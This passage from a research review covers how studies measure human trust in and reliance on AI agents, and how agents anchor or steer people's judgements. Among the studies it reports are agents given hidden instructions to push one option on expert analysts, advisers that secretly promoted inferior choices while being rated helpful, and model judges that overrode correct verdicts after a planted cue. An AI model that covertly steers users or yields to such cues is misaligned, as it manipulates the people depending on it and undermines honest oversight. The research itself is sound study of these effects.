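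Experts who reviewed the questionnaire for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, found a more basic problem. Jian and colleagues tested single words but didn't report how they turned them into the statements that make up the questionnaire, and it is unclear whether they ever tested those statements. The reviewers also found no reported test of validity.

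Some of the statements fit agents badly. Reporting familiarity with the system raises the trust score, but an employee may know an agent well because she has spent a year correcting its mistakes. "The system provides security" suits an alarm better than it suits software that fills in forms.

The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 statements in a newer questionnaire, published by Körber in 2019. They cover six topics: the system's competence, its predictability, its developers' intentions, the person's familiarity with similar systems, their general tendency to trust, and their overall trust in the system. Separate scores are useful because people can respond differently to "The system works reliably" and "The developers are trustworthy." The employee might think an agent reads receipts perfectly and still worry about what the company does with them.

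Other researchers ask a single question. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people after each of 30 problems to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted an AI assistant to help with a task. A single question is quick enough to repeat, but unlike a longer questionnaire, it doesn't let researchers check whether answers to several items agree.

Both long and short questionnaires usually produce one trust rating for everything the agent does. One employee might rate the agent 5 out of 7 on both invoices and photographed receipts, while another might rate it 7 on invoices and 3 on receipts. Both would probably give it an overall rating of 5. Researchers can capture the difference by asking about each kind of task separately.

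Trust ratings also depend on when people are asked. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies have measured trust only at the end of the experiment. In that paper's experiment, 75 people did 40 memory trials with an automated aid and rated their trust after each one. Outcome bias, which means judging advice by how things turned out, significantly affected how they adjusted their ratings. An employee who rates her agent just after the finance department rejects a claim may therefore give the agent a lower score than she would have the day before.

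Ratings can change even when a system's performance does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Its accuracy stayed constant, but participants thought it got worse over time. In two similar experiments, where the system picked out the words that best identified a text's topic, participants thought it got better.

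The task also affected people's ratings. Those who corrected the boxes by hand trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. Correcting the lists of words had no such effect. The researchers attribute the difference to subjectivity, since the choice of words is partly a matter of taste and the position of a box is not. If they are right, two employees could rate the same expense agent differently just because one of them has to fix its mistakes.

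### Measures of reliance

To measure behaviour, researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, show them the system's answer, and let them answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone followed the advice or already agreed with it.

The simplest measure is the switch rate:

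switch rate = times the person adopted the system's answer / times their first answer differed from it

If the employee and the agent disagree on how to categorize 20 expenses and she switches to the agent's category for 12 of them, her switch rate is 60%.

For numerical answers, researchers can also measure how far people move. Suppose she expects a trip to cost $100, the agent advises $160, and she settles on $145. The weight of advice is

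(final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.75

A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. A mean of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice or from one in which half the people adopted it in full and the rest ignored it.

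Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right. For that, researchers need ground truth and two separate rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers given

under-reliance = right answers rejected / right answers given

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ana and Ben each accept 80 of its answers:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
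| Wrong answers accepted | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 0% | 80% |

Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so his decisions don't depend on whether the agent is right. If each question has two possible answers, and rejecting one means choosing the other, Ana gets 100 right answers. Ben gets 68, from the 64 right answers he accepted and the 4 wrong ones he rejected. He would have got 80 by accepting everything. An acceptance rate that matches the agent's accuracy is therefore not evidence of calibrated trust.

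Studies also differ in which cases they count. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person and the system disagreed at first. The older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe also counts a person as over-reliant if they started with a wrong answer, received the same wrong answer from the system and kept it, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

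A newer pair of measures looks at what people did when exactly one side was right:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer / times they were wrong at first and the system was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer / times they were right at first and the system was wrong

Suppose Ben's first answer is wrong in 20 cases where the agent is right, and he switches to the agent's answer in 15 of them. His first answer is right in 10 cases where the agent is wrong, and he keeps it in 4. His relative AI reliance is 75% and his relative self-reliance is 40%. His overall switch rate is (15 + 6) / 30 = 70%, which doesn't show that he is fairly good at taking good advice but poor at resisting bad advice. Someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, so researchers need to report both.

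### Delegating, approving, intervening and checking

These measures don't transfer directly to agents, because few people do a whole task themselves before giving it to an agent. An employee who files her own expense report first has no reason to ask for another. Researchers can instead record what she does at the points where she has a choice:

| Behaviour | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
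| Delegating | Share of tasks given to the agent when the person could have done them another way | She gives it the hotel bills but enters taxi fares herself |
| Approving | Share of wrong plans or actions approved, and share of right ones rejected | She approves a report that contains a made-up fare |
| Intervening | Share of wrong steps corrected, and share of right steps changed | She moves a correctly filed breakfast to the wrong category |
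| Checking | Share of items for which the person opened the evidence, by how reliable the agent is on them | She opens the taxi photograph but not the hotel invoice |

The measures in the middle two rows apply the idea of over- and under-reliance, so researchers have to know which steps were wrong, either by planting the errors or by having someone check the trajectory. Companies can log approval rates in deployed products, but unless they know which steps were wrong, they can't tell whether a high rate comes from an excellent agent or an inattentive user.

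One approval may also cover many actions. If the employee clicks "submit" on a report with five correct lines and one invented fare, she accepts all six lines at once. If researchers record this as a single wrong approval, they overlook the five lines she was right to accept. A record of which receipts she opened would show which lines she checked before accepting them.

Delegating and checking also happen at different stages. People delegate before they see any work, so their choice depends on what they expect. They decide whether to check after they see the result, which may look convincing.

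### Approving plans and actions in Plan-Then-Execute

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used several of these measures with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers randomly assigned 248 participants to four groups, which differed in whether people could edit the plan and whether they could control its execution. People who controlled the execution could approve each action, give feedback, or replace the action with their own.

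Everyone worked on the same six tasks. At each stage, they said yes or no to whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored trust in the plan as calibrated if a person trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a weaker one:

calibrated trust in the plan = 1 if (trust = yes and quality = 5) or (trust = no and quality < 5), otherwise 0

They scored trust in the execution in the same way, but against whether the result was correct.

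The average for trust in plans was about 0.5 in all four groups. A person who trusted every plan would also score 0.5, because three of the original plans were flawed and three were correct. From the published scores, we can work out how many people in the fully automatic group, where nobody could change anything, trusted each plan:

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
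|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans, almost as many as trusted the correct ones (87%). He et al. think the flawed plans misled people by being clearly structured and covering most of what each task required.

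However, part of the problem is the score, which depended on the quality of the plan, while the question was about the outcome. People who trusted the plan for the credit card bill counted as miscalibrated, although the agent got the right result 78% of the time. For the trip, trusting the plan counted as well calibrated, even though the agent nearly always got a wrong result by choosing an unsuitable itinerary during execution.

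Trust in the execution doesn't have this problem, and people also accepted a lot of bad work there. In the fully automatic group, the agent never completed the currency exchange correctly, yet 52% of people trusted the execution.

Of the 124 participants who controlled the execution, 114 changed at least one of the agent's actions or gave feedback on one. They replaced the agent's action 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. Their involvement raised the rate of correct results for the trip from 6% to about 23%. Editing plans was riskier. It raised the success rate for the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%, but success on the alarm fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan, which was already correct, and not the execution. Overall, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% with both kinds. Judged only by how often they intervened, these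 participants would have looked suitably sceptical, although some of them were breaking plans that worked.

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed the answers to Körber's questionnaire, which people filled in at the end. Overall trust scores on the questionnaire correlated strongly (0.70) with people's general tendency to trust automated systems. That tendency had a slight negative correlation (−0.17) with calibrated trust in the execution. The 0.70 correlation is probably inflated because both scores come from the same questionnaire, but it suggests that a trust score depends a good deal on who is answering.

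The agent is now very old, so its success rates have little bearing on current agents. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot had considered riskiest, so the study can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of a risky task.

### How well stated trust predicts behaviour

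Srinivasan and Thomason compared stated trust with the decision that came right after it. Participants answered school science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients, with a simulated assistant advising them. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust again. The researchers pooled all the disagreements between people and the assistant, grouped them by the most recent trust rating, and calculated how often people switched to the assistant's answer at each rating. The correlation between trust rating and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three versions of the experiment.

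These near-perfect correlations describe group averages, not individual decisions. Suppose people's chance of switching rises steadily from 40% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, and all 11 ratings are equally common. The correlation between the ratings and the average switch rates is then 1, but the correlation between the ratings and individual decisions is only about 0.13, because knowing someone's trust barely helps to predict their next decision. Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within one person. If trusting people always switch and suspicious people never do, the correlation will be high even if nobody's behaviour changes when their own trust goes up or down.

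The doctors' results show the size of the effect more clearly. The doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These differences are large, but they come from only 20 doctors. Even when their trust was high, they rejected about three in four wrong diagnoses, so their ratings did not fully determine their decisions. Asking for a rating before every problem may also have strengthened the link between ratings and decisions, since someone who has just written down a 9 may feel some pressure to act consistently with it.

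Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this by leaving all ratings to the end. They ran four preregistered experiments, which means that they recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always for the wrong answer, and a mixed one for each half of the time. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people adopted its answer:

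| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults online) | yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied much more on the assistant that had been right. Without this feedback, they did not measurably learn which assistant to follow, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Reliance was lower in the third experiment because its last question was the one each participant had been most sure about and had answered correctly, whereas the last question in the first two experiments was one they had been unsure about.

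In the third experiment, another 217 students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a helpful source and 6% followed one from an unhelpful source, so people could also learn which source to follow without any chance to build rapport with it. In the fourth experiment, some participants got their advice from another person instead. Across all five conversations, including those that began in agreement, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. The AI already had a lead in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. Among people who disagreed with their adviser at the start of that conversation, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

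In the third experiment, the researchers made the assistant wrong on the last question every time, so the 67% is the share of people who gave up a correct answer after learning to trust a good assistant. This is over-reliance by the formula above. But following the assistant was reasonable, because each of these people had just learned that it had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Measures of over-reliance count bad outcomes, including those that follow from sensible decisions.

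People's ratings mostly agreed with their behaviour. People who got feedback rated helpful assistants as more reliable than unhelpful ones and thought the helpful ones had made fewer errors. When ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the assistant's quality. In the second experiment, people relied on all three assistants about equally but thought the helpful one had been wrong less often (3.0 on a 7-point scale, against 4.0 for the other two). In the third, people without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive than the helpful one but followed it just as often.

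The gap is most striking in the first experiment, where people rated how likely they would be to follow the unhelpful assistant's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just followed it. Part of this gap comes from the design. People gave the rating after learning the answer to the last question, so they knew more than when they decided. They had also been so unsure about that question that about 40% would have switched by chance.

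In the second experiment, nearly everyone followed the assistant on the last question, which left little room for its past record to make a difference. The third experiment is better evidence of a real gap because reliance wasn't close to 0% or 100%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may notice signs of poor advice without being sure enough to act on them. They also point out that participants weren't paid for right answers and that the assistants had been instructed to give wrong ones, whereas most assistants err by accident.

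### Why people rely on agents they don't trust

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they asked the AI more often. They worried about looking incompetent in front of a person, while the AI was private and always available. One student called the AI "terrible" at mathematics but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

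Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and nobody observed the habits the students described. But the interviews do show how someone can distrust a system and use it every day without contradiction. A student at 2 AM is choosing between the AI and no help, and a source that is often wrong can still be better than nothing, especially if she can check its answer. Participants in Jones and colleagues' second experiment were in a similar position on their last question, since they had hardly any idea of the answer.

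The cost of checking can also separate trust from reliance. Suppose the employee thinks that a line in her report has a probability q of being wrong. An undetected error would cost her L, a check costs her c in time and effort, and a check always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile only if

q × L > c

Suppose a user thinks the agent misreads one photographed receipt in ten, an error would cost her $9, and checking takes three minutes, which she values at $1.50. The expected loss from not checking is 0.1 × $9 = $0.90, so she skips the check. If an error would instead lead to an audit that takes time she values at $200, the expected loss is $20, so she checks, even though she trusts the agent just as much.

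Research on people's behaviour fits this reasoning. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to over-rely on a system when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, such as when they risk sending an unprofessional email to their boss rather than misjudging the mood of a tweet.

Small changes to the interface can also change reliance while trust stays about the same. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons the assistant might be wrong, but only when their last trust rating was 9 or 10. They then accepted 10% to 23% fewer wrong answers than people with equally high ratings who saw no reasons. In a separate test with the science questions, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance at high trust.

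It is therefore safer to call what these studies record "reliance", because "revealed trust" implies a conclusion about what people believe. When the employee skips a $1.50 check on a line where an error would cost her $9, we learn only that she thinks the chance of an error is below 1.50 / 9, or about 17%. She may think the agent is nearly perfect or wrong one time in ten. We learn even less if her employer requires her to use the agent and gives her no time to check its work.

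Inferring trust from richer records of behaviour has proved difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict people's trust ratings from features of their interactions with the assistant, but neither simple rules nor trained models could reliably identify when trust was high or low.

A better approach is to vary the cost of an error and see when people start to check. Suppose a check always costs the employee $1.50, and she starts checking photographed receipts once an error would cost her $15. She must put the chance of an error in a receipt at about 1.50 / 15, or 10%. If she doesn't start checking invoices until an error would cost her $150, she must put the chance of an error in an invoice at about 1%. These estimates would show how much she trusts the agent with each kind of document, and researchers could compare them with the agent's actual error rates.

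## Anchoring and deference when people work with an agent

Unlike participants in the two-step experiments, an employee who uses an agent usually sees its answer before forming her own. For example, she considers whether a hotel breakfast belongs under lodging only after the agent has filed it under meals. By then, the agent's choice may already have influenced hers.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

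Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a value or answer they saw first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries among United Nations members was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

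An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not nearly enough.

The anchoring index measures the strength of the effect:

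anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Suppose two groups of judges score the same trajectory. One group hears that an earlier reviewer gave it 3 out of 10, and the other hears 8. If the first group's median score is 5 and the second's is 7, the index is (7 − 5) / (8 − 3) = 0.4.

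Researchers can calculate this index even if nobody answered before seeing the anchor, which isn't possible with the weight of advice. But they have to vary the anchor, so they can't calculate the index from ordinary ratings.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) uses a different ratio: the distance from the estimate to the anchor, divided by the distance from the true value to the anchor. A lower value means stronger anchoring. The ratio averaged 0.51 when people saw the anchor before the relevant information and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards. A single value is hard to interpret, because people who know little might have guessed close to the anchor even without seeing it. Comparing the two orders is more informative, and it suggests that an anchor biases estimates more when people see it before the evidence.

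Experience may not do much to reduce anchoring. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

### Where an anchor enters an agent study

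The agent's answer is the most obvious anchor. If the agent has already entered $34 for a taxi, an employee trying to remember the fare will probably think of something near $34. Researchers have studied machine recommendations as anchors since at least *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020).

The agent's own summary of its work can also anchor a judge. A judge who first reads that "all six expenses are in" may look through the trajectory for six expenses rather than check whether each amount is right. *First Impressions* (2026) tested something similar with AI summaries and customer reviews. The summaries affected people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same effect in either position.

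An earlier score from a colleague or a model judge may also anchor judges, so Gupta and Chandwani hid the model judges' scores from their experts. Replacing people with models does not remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested model judges that could inspect the full trajectory and the environment, and found that a single plainly worded cue made every one of them overturn a substantial number of correct verdicts. The proprietary models often collected the right evidence and stated the right conclusion, then overrode it to match the cue.

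### Anchoring, persuasion and saving effort

Deference means adopting the agent's position without independent grounds for it. An employee may accept the agent's suggestion of "meals" for the hotel breakfast because it was the first category she saw, which is anchoring. She may instead accept it because the agent gave her a reason, which is persuasion and need not be deference if she weighs the reason and finds it good. Or she may accept it to save effort because she doesn't care enough to look up the policy, in which case she may have no opinion about the breakfast even after she clicks "accept".

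The final choice is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to vary something else to tell them apart. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment that separates the first two. Participants choose a portfolio, see one recommended by an AI, and may then revise their own. Some see only the recommended numbers, and others also see a written rationale. Any additional shift toward the AI's portfolio in the second group comes from the rationale.

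To test whether people defer to save effort, researchers can change how hard it is to think a task through or how much people are rewarded for being right. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites an experiment in which people anchored more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time. This result also shows that the categories overlap, because people with less time have less chance to adjust away from an anchor.

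These problems need different remedies. Hiding the agent's answer until the judge has formed a view should reduce anchoring, but it won't help a judge who later hears only one side of an argument. Neither hiding the answer nor presenting both sides will help a judge who just wants to finish.

### Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies or treatments.

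The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, give a confidence interval, and recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

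Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions that the analysts faced:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | adjusting for differences between farms | difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Farms covered | all members | enrolled farms only |
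| Weighting | by production | every farm equally |
| Recommendation | extend the service | close it |

Each decision had two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received a hidden instruction to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

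The usual measures of over-reliance don't work here because neither option is wrong. Agreement alone isn't informative either. If every agent had argued for yield per hectare and most analysts had chosen it, they might simply have preferred it all along. But the coin flip made the analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare the same, on average, as those whose agent favoured yield per cost. Any difference between the two groups' choices, beyond chance, must therefore come from the agent:

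effect of the lean = P(chose A if the agent favoured A) − P(chose A if the agent favoured B)

Across the first four decisions, this effect was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001). Equivalently, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, since an agent with no influence would match them half the time (50% + 72% / 2 = 86%). If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent agreed by chance in about half of them.

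*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, gives more detail on how this happened. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed (p < 0.001).

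The result for the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned toward one recommendation, analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make it (p = 0.069), which the registered analysis did not count as significant. The share of analysts whose recommendation conflicted with their own estimate rose by 23 points with the agent, which was also not significant (p = 0.110). However, each analyst made only one recommendation, and a simple comparison of two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about 27 points, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

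The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the choice of measure and method can move an estimate above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans on the analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With 16 possible combinations of leans and only 50 people, though, some of that accuracy could be luck.

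Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The 77% figure is good evidence that the agent's reasoning got into the analysts' accounts. The 15% figure is harder to interpret, since people who justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. They may have been persuaded by the agent or just gone along with it, and Herdagdelen and colleagues say that the trial can't show which.

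*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an account by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences, but a trust questionnaire would evidently have predicted poorly who deferred. Deferring may have been sensible, since the same account reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who has watched an agent write good code for an hour has some reason to respect its views on method, but good code is much weaker evidence about whether a cooperative should care more about land or money.

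The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, nearly a third had two years of experience or less, and none of them faced any consequences from the recommendation. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also had instructions to take a side, so the 86% figure does not estimate how often people follow an ordinary agent. Even without an assigned side, though, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used it, agreement caused by the model's tendencies could be mistaken for independent confirmation.

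Since both options were defensible, the trial also doesn't show whether people would have followed the agent if it had favored a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options for a financial or emotional problem, consult an AI adviser and rate them again. Advisers that secretly aimed to promote an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8. Between 76% and 87% of people still called these advisers helpful.

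People don't follow AI advice on everything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person, and neither kind of conversation changed what people gave. These participants were dividing their own money, had stated a preference before the conversation, and needed no technical knowledge. Any of these differences could explain why they were less easily influenced than the analysts.

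### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

People can also defer to an AI by answering a question they would otherwise have left blank. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

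The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong. In some conditions, participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining:

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | no | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b (310) | no | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2 (812) | no | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
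| 2 | yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 (843) | no | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (853) | no | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, and the results were much the same. People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

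Only the second experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake. The abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the results with money at stake. When no money was at stake, confidence was more than two and a half times as high with AI as without it. Rating their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few declined in this experiment.

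Incentives helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment) and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this. AI had a large effect and money a small one, whether or not the other was present.

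With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people without AI were right 27% of the time and wrong 32% of the time, so they lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost about 36 cents.

The fall in accuracy is a product of the design, since people who follow wrong advice will be wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one, so following advice from one of those models could have raised accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no obvious way to know that, and it is reasonable to answer a question when a usually reliable source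 has just supplied the answer. The experiments do establish that people rarely withheld an answer when they had been given a fluent one, even when a mistake cost them money.

An agent study that lets judges abstain could have the same problem. A judge who can't tell whether the taxi fare is right might tick "can't say" if she sees only the form, but "correct" if she also reads a closing message in which the agent says the fare is right.

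### Judging first

If an early answer does the most harm, people could form their own view before seeing it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants rated them less favourably. A developer who chose between interfaces by preference votes alone might therefore pick the one that causes more over-reliance.

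Judging first can also cause the opposite error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people who had formed a strong opinion from their first reading of a long text overrode correct suggestions from an AI. People don't always keep their first opinion, either. The analysts who volunteered a view switched sides 60% of the time, though that figure doesn't show what would happen if researchers required everyone to write one down.

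People could write down answers to only the most important questions instead of doing the whole task first. Before she opens the finished report, the employee could note the total she expects and where she thinks the breakfast belongs. This takes a minute, but it covers only the decisions she can think of in advance.

### Interfaces that show decisions the agent made unasked

Agents make many decisions that don't occur to the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a correct price on the website, but it is the price for state residents, and some of the children live elsewhere. The teacher can check every step and still miss the problem, because nothing tells her that residency affects the price.

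The researchers, mostly at the University of Washington, tested a display that shows such alternatives after the agent has finished. They recruited 48 people with some training in statistics and gave each of them two questions, one about extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result of nine defensible analyses. For the other, they saw three or all nine, with the choices behind each. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

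People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight (weight of advice fell by 0.28, interval 0.15 to 0.41), and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task more complex (0.67 points on a 9-point scale) and the presentation harder to follow (0.41 points). Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add little, though the comparison was too small to be sure. Two-thirds of participants preferred the display with alternatives.

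Only six of the 48 people named a specific alternative variable or model when asked what they would try next. This supports showing people alternatives rather than expecting them to think of their own.

The reduction in "over-reliance" shows that people use additional results when they get them, which is useful but less surprising than a cure for a bias. Someone who sees only one analysis cannot know that it is extreme, so moving toward it is reasonable. The researchers also removed outlying values of the weight of advice, which they had not planned to do. Human experts wrote the alternatives, and an agent that generates its own might leave out the one that matters.

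*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a second assistant that Pu and several colleagues at Google DeepMind built to show users an agent's decisions while the agent is still working. Sidecar sits beside the agent's chat, reads its progress, and lists decisions the agent has made and ideas the user could explore. It can't change the agent's work. Sixteen employees of a large technology company built small web tools or made short videos, once with Sidecar and once without.

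With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. On 7-point scales, their median rating rose from 3.5 to 5 for feeling involved in the agent's work and from 4 to 6 for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of. Six people discovered unwanted decisions during a run instead of at the end. One of them realised what kind of game the agent was building in time to change it.

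Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Participants had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's progress. Suggestions that looked too far ahead were the most tiring. What was relevant also depended on the person. A designer without a coding background saw decisions about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font.

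This is early evidence from 16 people in hour-long sessions. Pu and colleagues collected ratings, logs and interviews but did not have the finished tools and videos independently assessed, so we don't know whether the extra effort improved them. Many participants also focused more on Sidecar than on the code. Sidecar is itself an AI system that selects which decisions people see, so people can anchor on it too. For example, an employee who sees a note about the breakfast category may reasonably assume that the taxi fare needed no note.

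### When the judge has worked with the agent

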